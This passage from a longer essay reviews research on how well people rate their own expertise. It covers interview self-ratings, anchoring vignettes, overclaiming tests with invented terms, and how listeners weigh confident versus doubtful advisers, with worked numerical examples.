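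Lippert now says that trivia questions are poor interview questions and that he wants to see reasoning. A commenter on his original post gave an example of how a nine out of ten would answer a question about the order in which a program dismantles an object. The answer begins "I don't know offhand" and then works out the order from how the language has to behave.

### Describing each level

Another remedy is to define the levels before asking for a rating. Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise*, asked developers to rate their skill in the programming language Java at the start and end of a questionnaire. The first scale ran from 1 to 6 and labelled only its ends, "novice" and "expert". The second used five levels from a well-known model of how people acquire skills, and described each one.

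| | Active Java developers | Very experienced developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 127 | 86 |
| Median programming experience | 10 years | 35 years |
| Median Java experience | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| Median first rating of own Java skill (out of 6) | 5 | 2 |
| Change once the levels had descriptions | None detectable (p = 0.47) | Small rise (p = 0.0009) |

Baltes and Diehl suggest that the very experienced developers may have underrated themselves at first, like the top performers in the Dunning-Kruger studies, and that the descriptions helped them correct this. But most of these developers had little experience with Java, the skill they were rating, so their low first ratings may have been fair. The researchers didn't test anyone's skill, and they say they can't tell whether the second ratings were more accurate.

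Some of the rise may also come from the arithmetic. To compare the two scales, Baltes and Diehl converted each first rating *x* with the formula

y = 1/5 + 4x/5

so that 1 stayed 1 and 6 became 5. A first rating of 2 became 1.8, and a 3 became 2.6. A developer who hadn't changed her mind would probably choose level 2 or 3 the second time, and the comparison would count that as a rise. First ratings of 4 and 5 became 3.4 and 4.2, so choosing the nearest level would count as a fall. Rounding would therefore tend to raise the ratings of the very experienced developers, who mostly started low. It would tend to lower those of the Java developers, who mostly started high, and might have hidden a small rise among them.

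The survey is better evidence on whether experience makes people modest, and its most experienced developers did not rate themselves lower than the others. In both groups, and in a third sample of 122 developers, people with more years of Java gave themselves clearly higher Java ratings, with correlations between 0.7 and 0.9. The developers with a median of 35 years of programming experience rated their general skill at 5.3 out of 6 on average, while the other two groups, with a median of 10 years, averaged 4.8. Baltes and Diehl stress that long experience doesn't guarantee skill, so these ratings may partly reflect how long people think it takes to become an expert.

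### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a method for comparing self-ratings from people who use the same scale differently. Before or after rating themselves, people use the scale to rate a few imaginary characters from short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. The researcher then ignores the raw number and looks at where each person placed herself among the characters.

An interviewer could describe three programmers. Ana can change an example program but needs help when it fails. Ben maintains a large program and finds most of its faults by himself. Chloe designs libraries that other teams depend on, and can explain how the language behaves in unusual cases. Two invented candidates might respond like this:

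| | Rates self | Rates Ana | Rates Ben | Rates Chloe | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 8 | 5 | 9 | 10 | Between Ana and Ben |
| Second candidate | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Between Ben and Chloe |

The first candidate has the higher number, but the second claims to be the better programmer. With three characters there are seven possible positions, since a candidate can match a character, fall between two, or be above or below all three. A candidate who rates Chloe below Ana has misread the descriptions or doesn't understand what they involve.

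The method assumes that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way, and that each person applies the same standard to herself as to the characters. The second assumption is less safe in a job interview, because a candidate has a reason to rate herself generously but no such reason with Ana. The first may also fail with a beginner, who may not realise how hard Chloe's work is. Kruger and Dunning's weakest students were poor judges of other people's grammar tests, and they might be poor judges of vignettes too.

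Vignettes also can't correct people's mistaken beliefs about themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks she can find most faults without help will rate herself equal to Ben, however carefully the interviewer describes him.

### How far a rating should change an interviewer's mind

Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants are experts and that experts are more modest, so that 10% of them rate themselves nine or ten, against 20% of the others. Then 2 experts and 16 others give a high rating, so an applicant with a high rating has a 2 in 18 chance of being an expert, or 11%. The remaining 18 experts and 64 others give a lower rating, so an applicant with a lower rating has an 18 in 82 chance, or 22%.

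The table compares this with the reverse assumption, that experts are more likely than others to give a high rating.

| | Experts who say 9 or 10 | Others who say 9 or 10 | Chance of expertise after a 9 or 10 | Chance of expertise after a lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are more modest | 10% | 20% | 11% | 22% |
| Experts are more confident | 20% | 10% | 33% | 18% |

Even if experts are more modest, the interviewer learns almost nothing from a modest answer. It raises the chance of expertise only from 20% to 22%, because most non-experts give modest answers too. It would raise the chance to 50% if only 18 of the 80 non-experts gave one, which would require more than three-quarters of them to rate themselves nine or ten. A high rating is more informative in either case, but the interviewer has to know which assumption is true before she can use it.

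Studies comparing self-rated and measured ability support the second assumption. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many studies, and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their own ability and their performance. Results from individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. People who rated themselves higher therefore tended to perform only slightly better. A later meta-analysis of 98 studies, with 54,566 participants, found a correlation of 0.31 between people's estimates of their own intelligence and their test results, or 0.39 after correcting for unreliable measurement.

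If self-ratings and ability both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.29 means that about 33% of people in the top fifth by self-rating are also in the top fifth by ability, compared with 17% of everyone else. These figures are very close to those in the second row of the table. Choosing the person with the higher self-rating identifies the more able of two people about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

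An interviewer will probably do worse than that. Someone has usually rejected the weakest applicants before the interview, so the remaining candidates differ less in ability. If the spread of ability is half as wide as before, a correlation of 0.29 falls to about 0.15, and the candidate with the higher self-rating is the better one only about 55 times in 100. A correlation also describes only the overall trend. It wouldn't show if ratings rose with skill for most programmers but the very best avoided saying ten.

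People judge themselves better under some conditions than others. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings correlated more strongly with performance when people rated a particular skill instead of a broad one, and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think* explains that people get fairly concrete feedback on their language, because listeners either understand them or don't, but seldom get feedback on their nonverbal skills. The question "How good are you at C++?" fails most of these conditions, since C++ is broad and complex. Some of the feedback programmers get is also misleading, because faulty C++ code can appear to work for a long time.

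In a 2014 news release from Iowa State University, Krizan advises employers to have people evaluate themselves on very specific criteria, which limit how they can interpret the ability. An interviewer who asks "Have you found a memory fault in a program that someone else wrote?" should get a more accurate answer than one who asks for a rating out of ten. The interviewer can also ask how the candidate found it.

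### Candidates who know what the interviewer wants

The calculations so far have assumed that ratings are honest, but candidates can easily change the number. oskarmellow recalls telling an interviewer that he was "like an 8 or 9" while thinking he was a six. Another contributor in the discussion reassured him that, in American culture at least, interviewers expect candidates to brag.

Other interviewers want modesty. The person who tells the Stroustrup story says he would probably not hire anyone who put themselves at the top of a scale. If this became common knowledge, some applicants might lower their ratings. In the example with modest experts, 2 experts and 16 others rated themselves nine or ten. If half of those 16 learn to say six and the two experts don't change their answers, 2 experts and 8 others still give a high rating. Someone with a high rating then has a 20% chance of being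 an expert, the same as everybody else. So only eight people in a hundred would have to change their answers to make the rating worthless. If more than eight did, a high rating would become a good sign.

Lippert's trick has the same weakness, because he published it. A candidate who has read his post knows to ask what ten means before answering, even if she would not have thought of it herself. Programmers also teach each other to ask. One described rating himself 6.5 on a system he had used for seven years, after which the interviewers said they wanted a ten. A reader told him that his mistake was giving a number before asking about the scale.

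Follow-up questions make feigned modesty harder to keep up. A candidate can memorise "about a six", but she needs to know the language to explain what someone at nine can do and why she can't do it yet. A well-prepared candidate could also memorise a few such gaps, so the interviewer needs to ask about the details.

### Men and women with equal scores

Honest candidates who have performed equally well may also describe themselves differently. In *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, Exley and Kessler (2022) ran experiments with over 4,000 online participants and over 10,000 school-aged children and teenagers. Women and girls described their performance on a maths and science task, a type of task people associate with men, less favourably than men and boys did. The gap appeared by the sixth grade, when American pupils are about eleven or twelve. According to the NBER's *Women Persistently Sell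 Themselves Short of Same-Skill Men* (2019), women reported doing worse on a test than men did, although their average scores were equal.

The gap between women's and men's self-descriptions remained when nobody stood to gain from a good description, so the participants weren't only trying to impress employers. A 2020 version of the paper reports that women still chose less favourable words than men with the same score, even when the researchers had told people exactly how well they had done and how they compared with others. Metaknowledge can't explain that difference, so improving people's metaknowledge wouldn't remove the gap. Anchoring vignettes might not either, if women apply a stricter standard to themselves than to other people.

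A small difference in how people rate themselves can have a large effect on a shortlist. Suppose, as an invented example, that men and women are equally skilled, but the men's ratings average 6.5 out of ten and the women's average 6. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and people round their ratings to whole numbers. An employer who interviews only people who say eight or more will see about 25 of every 100 men and 16 of every 100 women. In their summary for VoxEU, Exley and Kessler advise caution in using people's descriptions of their own performance to make decisions about hiring, promotion or pay.

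Preferring modest candidates doesn't solve the problem. With the same numbers, an employer who interviews only people who rate themselves six or lower will see about 63 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, although the two groups are equally good at the job.

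## Claims to know terms that do not exist

If a candidate says he is familiar with "cholarine", an interviewer can be sure he is mistaken, because psychologists made the word up. Researchers call invented items like this foils. But she can't prove that his self-rating of eight out of ten should have been a six, because the scale has no agreed meaning.

### How the technique works

In a 1972 consumer survey, Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with a set of nonexistent items. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire that mixes a few made-up terms with many real ones, so that the same answers measure both knowledge and the tendency to overclaim.

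1. Collect real terms from a field and add foils that sound as though they belong. Paulhus and colleagues used 120 real items and 30 foils across ten subjects. Their physical sciences list puts "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid" among terms such as "asteroid" and "plate tectonics".
2. Ask people to rate their familiarity with each item, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").
3. Count every rating above a chosen cutoff, such as 0, as a claim to know the item.
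4. Work out the share of real terms and the share of foils that each person claims.
5. Subtract the share of foils from the share of real terms to get accuracy, and average the two shares to get bias.

Here are two invented people who took the same test.

| | Real terms claimed | Foils claimed | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 50% | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70 |
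| Ivan | 70% | 5% | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | (0.70 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.375 |

Ruth looks more knowledgeable if the tester counts only the real terms. But she also claims to know half of the foils, which don't exist, so her claims are weaker evidence of knowledge than Ivan's. The students Paulhus and colleagues tested claimed an average of 44% of the real terms and 25% of the foils, counting any rating above 0 as a claim.

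Researchers usually replace the subtraction and the average with formulas from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Every term gives a person some feeling of familiarity, which is usually stronger for real terms than for foils, and she claims a term if the feeling passes her personal threshold. *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* gives the formulas:

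d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = (z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of real terms claimed and F the share of foils. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Accuracy, d′, measures how well a person's feelings of familiarity separate real terms from foils. Bias, c, is higher for people who claim terms on weaker feelings of familiarity. Ruth's accuracy is 1.28 and her bias 0.64, while Ivan's are 2.17 and −0.56, so the formulas rank them as the simpler scores do. Paulhus and colleagues repeated the calculation for all six possible cutoffs on the scale and averaged the results.

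### What the scores can hide

Ivan's higher accuracy doesn't prove that he knows more than Ruth. Suppose that people simply know a term or don't, and that they bluff about some of the terms they don't know. The foils then show how often a person bluffs, and we can work out how many real terms she knows:

share known = (H − F) / (1 − F)

By this formula, Ruth knows 80% of the real terms and Ivan about 68%. She claims the 80% she knows plus half of the rest, or 90% in all. The signal detection formulas rank Ivan first because they treat her claims to know foils as a sign that real and invented terms feel alike to her. The questionnaire alone may not show which account is right, but a tester could find out by asking both people to explain ten real terms chosen at random.

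The bias score is also easy to misread because it rises with knowledge. An expert who claims 95% of real terms and 5% of foils has a bias of 0.50, while a weak candidate who claims 40% of real terms and 30% of foils has a bias of 0.35. The formula for c ranks them the same way. Paulhus and colleagues therefore advise researchers to control for accuracy statistically before they relate bias to other variables. An interviewer with a single candidate can't do that, so she should look at the share of foils the candidate claims. That share is less reliable because it uses only a fifth of the answers. On a short list with three foils, claiming just one produces a score of 33%.

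### Feeling like an expert and being one

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015) that people who think they know a lot about a subject claim to know more made-up terms from it. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were made up: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The higher people rated their general knowledge, the more knowledge they claimed of the made-up terms, even after the researchers allowed for their actual knowledge.

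The same pattern appeared in biology, literature, philosophy and geography. It was specific to the subject, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology in particular.

People who thought they were experts might have claimed to know made-up terms to show off. To check this, the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms were fictitious. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, reports that the warning made people more willing to answer "never heard of it", but those who thought they were experts still claimed to know more of the fictitious terms than the others did. This suggests they sincerely felt they recognised the terms, though 49 people are too few to rule out that the warning moderately changed the link between self-rated expertise and false claims.

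In the last study, the researchers changed how knowledgeable participants felt by randomly assigning them to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher than the other groups did, and were more likely to claim they knew places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. The quiz can't have taught them anything about an invented town, so feeling knowledgeable probably caused the extra claims.

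Fradera's headline calls these people experts, but the researchers had sorted them by how much they thought they knew. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), the same three researchers looked at actual knowledge and found the opposite effect. Across 17 of their studies, people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim to know foils from it. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported this, as did an experiment that manipulated expertise. The researchers call the protection modest and found that it was greatest among people who thought of themselves as experts.

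They also found that knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term, while others were more likely to deliberate. Deliberating may lead to errors, because someone who doesn't recognise "meta-toxin" can work out what it ought to mean from its parts and mistake the result for a memory.

The findings of 2015 and 2024 are consistent because feeling like an expert and being one are different things, even though they often go together. Suppose that 80% of experts and 25% of novices rate their own knowledge highly, and that people claim foils at these invented rates:

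| Share of foils claimed | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People with a low self-rating | 12% | 10% |
| People with a high self-rating | 45% | 20% |

If a researcher tests 100 novices and 100 experts and sorts them by self-rating, she will find that confident people claim to know 26% of the foils and the rest 12%, which is the 2015 result. If she compares experts with novices who rate themselves equally, she will find the 2024 result, that experts claim fewer foils and the gap is wider among confident people. If she compares all the experts with all the novices, the difference is small, 18% against 20%, because most of the experts are in the confident group, where people claim more foils.

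This partly supports the argument for expert modesty. Knowing more helps people notice that they don't know a particular term, as the argument assumes. But experts can be better at this and still rate their overall knowledge higher than novices do, as the Swedish academics did.

### What an introductory course does

The introductory courses in finance and psychology increased overclaiming, whereas they should have reduced it if knowledge protects people. The finance students also became more confident that they could answer questions about the invented terms, according to *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025). They gave these ratings under incentives, so careless answers are a less likely explanation.

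The short GPS lesson also increased overclaiming, and it gives stronger evidence of cause because the researchers assigned people to it at random. Participants imagined they were working as consultants. Even after the researchers controlled for test scores, those who had taken the lesson were more confident than the others about real GPS material it didn't cover.

Atir and Dunning found support in their tests for both of their explanations, the feeling of expertise and the rough framework that a course provides. A student who has learned what an annualized return is may reason that "annualized credit" must be credit expressed as a yearly rate. A student who merely feels like an expert may claim to know the term without having any meaning in mind. An interviewer can tell them apart by asking what the term means.

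In the invented table, a student might begin as a novice who rates herself low and claims 12% of foils. After one course she rates herself highly but still knows little, and she claims 45%. Years of further study bring her down to 20%. Beginners' confidence follows a similar path when it exceeds their accuracy after a few cases. A student who takes one course and then stops could keep claiming foils at the higher rate, which may be why the psychology students were still overclaiming after two years. On this account, people who have recently learned the basics are the most likely to claim foils, and they include many applicants for junior jobs.

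### Whether claiming a foil shows dishonesty

Paulhus and colleagues see overclaiming as a form of self-enhancement, a tendency to see or present oneself too favourably. In one of their studies, 137 students met weekly in small groups for seven weeks and then rated one another. Students with higher bias scores seemed more boastful and egotistical to the rest of their group, and scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire.

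Other researchers have had trouble confirming this. Ludeke and Makransky, in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, compared 704 adults' self-descriptions with their peers' descriptions of them and with a test of ability. They found minimal support for using the bias score to identify people who misrepresent themselves. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports no link between overclaiming and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy (the dark triad), but a medium-sized correlation with confidence.

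The choice of foils may explain some of the disagreement. Paulhus and colleagues kept foils that helped distinguish narcissists from other people, so a link with narcissism was partly built into their questionnaire. Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* adds that bias is associated with narcissism only when people value the subject. Someone who doesn't care about fashion has no reason to exaggerate her knowledge of it.

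Job applicants do have a reason to exaggerate. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, gave 519 applicants for firefighting jobs a questionnaire that included made-up terms related to the work. Applicants who overclaimed more also scored higher on other signs of faking, although the researchers say that each of those signs is flawed. In a simulated job application with 252 people, participants exaggerated more about subjects relevant to the job than about irrelevant ones. Testers who want to catch deliberate exaggeration should therefore invent terms related to the job, since an applicant for a programming job has little reason to pretend to know an opera.

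Claiming to know a foil, or invented term, is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of lying. Stav Atir told the University of Wisconsin's business school magazine that overclaiming isn't the same as lying, and that about 39% of physicians in one study claimed to know at least one invented medical term (Malina, 2025, *WSB's Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*). That figure depends heavily on how many foils the doctors saw. If they saw ten, and each doctor had only a 5% chance of claiming to know each one, about 40% would claim to know at least one.

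### Honest confusion

Some people who claim to know a foil are thinking of something real. Paulhus and colleagues admit that "cholarine" may attract people who have heard of chlorine, and that some may take it for a typing error. Someone who has never heard of chlorine wouldn't make this mistake, so a foil like this can penalise a little knowledge more than complete ignorance. "Cashmere, Oregon" has the same problem, because neighbouring Washington has a real town called Cashmere.

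A foil may also turn out to be a real term, because technical fields constantly produce new names. A word that a tester invented for a programming quiz could already be the name of a small software tool. The tester should search for each foil before using it and ask several practitioners whether they recognize it. She should also give every candidate the same real terms, since people claim to know more foils when the terms around them are familiar.

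The best safeguard is to ask candidates what they know about each term they claim to recognize. Someone who misread "cholarine" as "chlorine" will describe a greenish gas used to disinfect water, and the interviewer can recognize the mistake. It is harder to excuse someone who says he used cholarine in his last job.

### Coaching and warnings

A candidate who has read about foils may answer more cautiously, which can make her answers more accurate. Suppose she knows 40% of the real terms and would normally claim to know half of everything else, including the foils. She would then claim 70% of the real terms and 50% of the foils. If she knows there are foils and claims only the terms she is sure of, she will claim 40% of the real terms and none of the foils, so the tester will learn exactly how much she knows.

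When Paulhus and colleagues warned students about the foils (the invented terms), the students overclaimed less, but the narcissists among them still overclaimed more than the others. In a separate experiment, 76 students who knew that foils could expose them answered one version of the questionnaire honestly and then tried to make the best possible impression on another. They overclaimed more on the second.

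Paulhus and colleagues caution that the scores become unreliable if only some people know that the test includes foils. Since some candidates will have read about the method, a tester should warn everybody. Knowing which terms are foils is a much bigger advantage, because a candidate can then claim every real term and no foils. Testers need to keep their foils secret and replace them often.

### Whether the scores predict performance

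The accuracy score is a fairly good measure of general ability. In the study of 137 students, it predicted IQ scores with a standardised coefficient of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship. Paulhus and Harms (2004) write that correlations between people's ratings of their own intelligence and their test scores rarely exceed 0.25 among college students or 0.40 in the general population. Paulhus's laboratory also reports that a questionnaire with foils predicted course performance and IQ better than short essays and multiple-choice questions did, and took less time. A replication by researchers who did not develop the method would be useful.

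Most jobs also require more than recognising terms. A programmer could know every term in a C++ textbook and still be unable to find a bug, so the accuracy score is better suited to screening for background knowledge than to replacing a practical test.

The evidence about claims to know foils, taken alone, is more mixed. Dunlop and colleagues cite several older studies in which applicants who claimed invented skills or experience did worse on objective performance tests. In their own simulation with 259 people, those who overclaimed during selection were more likely to behave badly afterwards, which reflects honesty more than skill.

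An interviewer should weigh a claim to know a foil differently depending on who makes it. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants are experts, and experts and novices claim to know foils at the invented rates in the table. The interviewer asks about one foil.

| | Chance of expertise before the foil | After claiming it | After not claiming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with a high self-rating | 44% | 26% | 54% |
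| Applicant with a low self-rating | 6% | 5% | 6% |

Among confident applicants, the foil helps separate experts from people who have learned just enough to feel like experts. It is almost useless with modest applicants, because few of them claim it whether they are experts or not. The interviewer would learn more by asking them about real terms. Even a confident applicant who claims the foil still has about a one in four chance of being an expert, so rejecting him for that alone would be a mistake.

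### Whether trick items are fair

Foils involve a small deception, and a strong candidate who discovers it may reasonably wonder how else the employer would deceive her. Telling everyone in advance that some items don't exist mostly removes this objection, but people will then claim to know fewer foils, so the employer will learn less about who exaggerates.

The way a tester presents a foil also matters. A written list with a "never heard of it" option makes it easy to admit ignorance. If an interviewer says in conversation, "You'll have used retroplex, of course", a candidate may assume that he misheard, or be reluctant to contradict someone who could hire him. His nod is then better evidence of politeness than of what he knows. Foils that differ from real terms by a letter or two may also be unfair to people who read slowly or are working in a second language, so testers measuring expertise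 should choose foils that don't look like misspellings.

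## How listeners respond to confidence and to admitted doubt

An interviewer can check a candidate's claims by slipping an invented term into a list. People listening to a financial adviser, a witness or a colleague usually have no such check, and they tend to take the speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic. The argument for expert modesty implies the opposite, that listeners should trust the person who sounds less sure.

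The shortcut works only if confidence and knowledge go together. Suppose two advisers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. One is 90% sure and the other 60% sure. If both are well calibrated and they worked independently, the probability that the surer one is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

and the listener should follow her. But if her "90%" answers are right only 60% of the time, the two advisers are equally likely to be right. If they are right only half the time, the listener should follow the other adviser.

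A person can become more confident without learning anything. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how this used to happen to eyewitnesses. An investigating officer might show a witness a lineup consisting only of suspects, then tell her that her hesitant choice was clearly correct. She would then sound surer, and by the trial she would give the jury an honest, confident identification that might be mistaken. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, the two researchers concluded that a witness's confidence is informative only when she first makes the identification. A consultant who has given the same forecast to twenty approving clients may have become surer of it in a similar way.

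### Preferring the adviser who sounds surer

The term "confidence heuristic" comes from Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In each of its three experiments, college students judged two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser favoured the same direction for every stock but was 15 percentage points surer, giving an 80% chance of a rise where the moderate adviser gave 65%. The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. Two of the experiments also examined whether his confidence affected how much the students thought he knew, and both found that it did.

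The students did see how the stocks performed, but a simplified version of the experiment shows why that may not have helped. Both advisers picked the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks. Suppose the moderate adviser says 75% every time and the extreme one says 90%. On the 18 stocks that both get right, the extreme adviser's forecast is closer to the outcome, so a student who compares them stock by stock will think he is the better forecaster. The moderate adviser does better overall only if the student gives enough weight to the six misses. One standard method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which penalizes large misses more heavily. The average penalty is then 0.19 for the moderate adviser and 0.21 for the extreme one. Few people would work that out in their heads, and the difference is small.

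Confidence also helps people gain status among their peers. In six studies reported in 2012 by the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues, overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups because they behaved in ways that made them look competent. The researchers also found that wanting status made people more overconfident. If these findings are right, overconfidence can benefit the person who has it, even while it misleads everyone else.

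### When listeners find out who was right

Confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility when listeners learn of a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked college students to judge witnesses in invented court cases. In one case, which The Psychologist describes, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident. The students at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

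The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed something about how each witness used confidence. The confident witness had been sure of something false, so there was less reason to trust her certainty about the accident. The other witness had sounded doubtful about something that turned out to be wrong, as a well-calibrated person would.

In 2008 MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney added a qualification, again using two opposing witnesses to a car accident. They concluded that a witness's credibility depends on whether she was justified in believing what she said. A witness might be certain that a shop was open at noon because she had read the hours on its door, when the owner had gone home ill. Listeners who know her reason have little cause to doubt the rest of her evidence. This matters for experts because, when they are wrong, they are often at least as confident as nonexperts. An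 expert who can explain why she was sure may lose less credibility after a mistake than one who can't.

Judging calibration, or how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy, takes some effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults and children aged five and six decided whom to believe. Both groups considered how confident and how accurate the speakers were, but only the adults noticed calibration. Adults became worse at this when they had to do another task at the same time.

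### Advice that listeners can check, and advice they can't

Price and Stone's students preferred overconfident advisers, while Tenney's students found overconfident witnesses less credible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the results differed because accuracy was easier to judge in Tenney's study. Tenney's students learned outright that each witness had made a mistake. Price and Stone's students had to keep track of 24 forecasts, apparently without being paid to get it right.

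To test this, Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants earned lottery tickets for accurate guesses. After each guess, they received advice from a fictional adviser who, the researchers said, had seen a full-body picture. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. Some were right about all of the first five photographs, and others were wrong about all five, by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned each person's actual weight right after submitting their final guess.

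In a second study with 377 people, the researchers also varied whether participants found out how accurate the adviser was. The table shows participants' credibility ratings, out of five, for each kind of adviser when they got this information free.

| Adviser | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Doubtful and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Doubtful and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
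| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy mattered most, and confidence made a wrong adviser look worse. Doubtful advisers who were right were judged slightly less favorably in the first study, and in the second the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. These advisers were badly calibrated too, since someone who is right 30% of the time has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being right five times in a row. But listeners had less reason to hold this against them, because anyone who followed their advice did well.

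Ratings don't show whether people follow advice, so the researchers also measured how far each participant moved towards it:

movement = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds, or 0.75 of the way, toward the advice. In the second study, one group was told after every photograph how close the adviser had been, another could buy that information for one lottery ticket per photograph, and a third never received it.

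| What participants could learn about accuracy | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards a doubtful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Told free every time | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Could pay to find out | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free information, the gap between confident and doubtful advisers could be due to chance, and people moved much further towards accurate advisers than inaccurate ones (0.82 against 0.53). With no information, they moved nearly all the way to what the confident adviser said. But they rated that adviser's credibility at only 3.54, compared with 4.41 for a confident adviser they could see was right. People can therefore follow a confident stranger's advice despite having reservations about him.

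When participants had to pay to check their adviser, only 44% ever did, although the information cost at most half of what they could win on one photograph. About 53% of those with a doubtful adviser bought information at least once, against 35% of those with a confident adviser, so confident advisers were checked less even though errors would have damaged their reputations more. Participants who bought nothing moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.42 towards a doubtful one. Among buyers, the figures were 0.67 and 0.68. Buyers may have been more careful people to begin with, but the overall difference between the two kinds of adviser doesn't depend on who chose to buy.

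This puts a modest expert at a disadvantage in fields where results arrive slowly or cost money to examine. Sah and colleagues note that weather and sports forecasters leave records anyone can look up, while the predictions of political candidates and management consultants are often too vague, too conditional or too distant to score. Their participants also received only a single written figure from a stranger, so the studies didn't test how much a confident voice or manner would add.

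### Doubt about the event and doubt about oneself

Sah's doubtful advisers expressed doubt by stating a low percentage, but people in conversation express it in many ways, and listeners react to them differently. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants predicted uncertain events, such as the results of sporting contests, after hearing advice. Participants thought less of advisers who began "I am not sure but", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability, or said that one result was more likely than another.

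Advisers can express uncertainty about an event or about their own knowledge. A perfectly informed adviser might say, "The home team has a 60% chance of winning." An adviser who says, "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win," could have the same degree of belief, but a listener may reasonably wonder whether someone else would know.

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, in which participants disliked an otherwise confident adviser adding "probably". But when they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty. So the students' preference for the extreme stock adviser does not reflect a general preference for certainty. Both stock advisers gave probabilities, and the students preferred the more extreme ones.

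In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had advisers put a confidence interval around a numerical estimate, as in "24 points, and almost certainly between 17 and 31". In all but one of the studies that compared advice with and without an interval, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant. But people tend to make their intervals too narrow, so an interval can be persuasive and still be inaccurate. A listener who finds an interval reassuring should ask how often the adviser's earlier intervals contained the correct value.

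Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. That makes sense, because an adviser who is only 70% sure of something nearly settled seems uninformed rather than careful.

### Uncertainty in published figures and in scientists

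Governments and newspapers often leave out the uncertainty in a statistic for fear of losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, suggests that this fear is exaggerated. Participants saw a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. One of the five was a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants' politics affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

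*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, a follow-up by Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues during the Covid-19 pandemic, covered several countries and gave similar results. A numerical range had little effect on trust, but a vague statement that the figure was uncertain slightly lowered trust in both the number and its source. Vague words may do more harm because they leave readers to guess how large the uncertainty is. "Unemployment fell by 100,000, though there is some uncertainty" could mean that the true fall was 95,000 or that unemployment rose.

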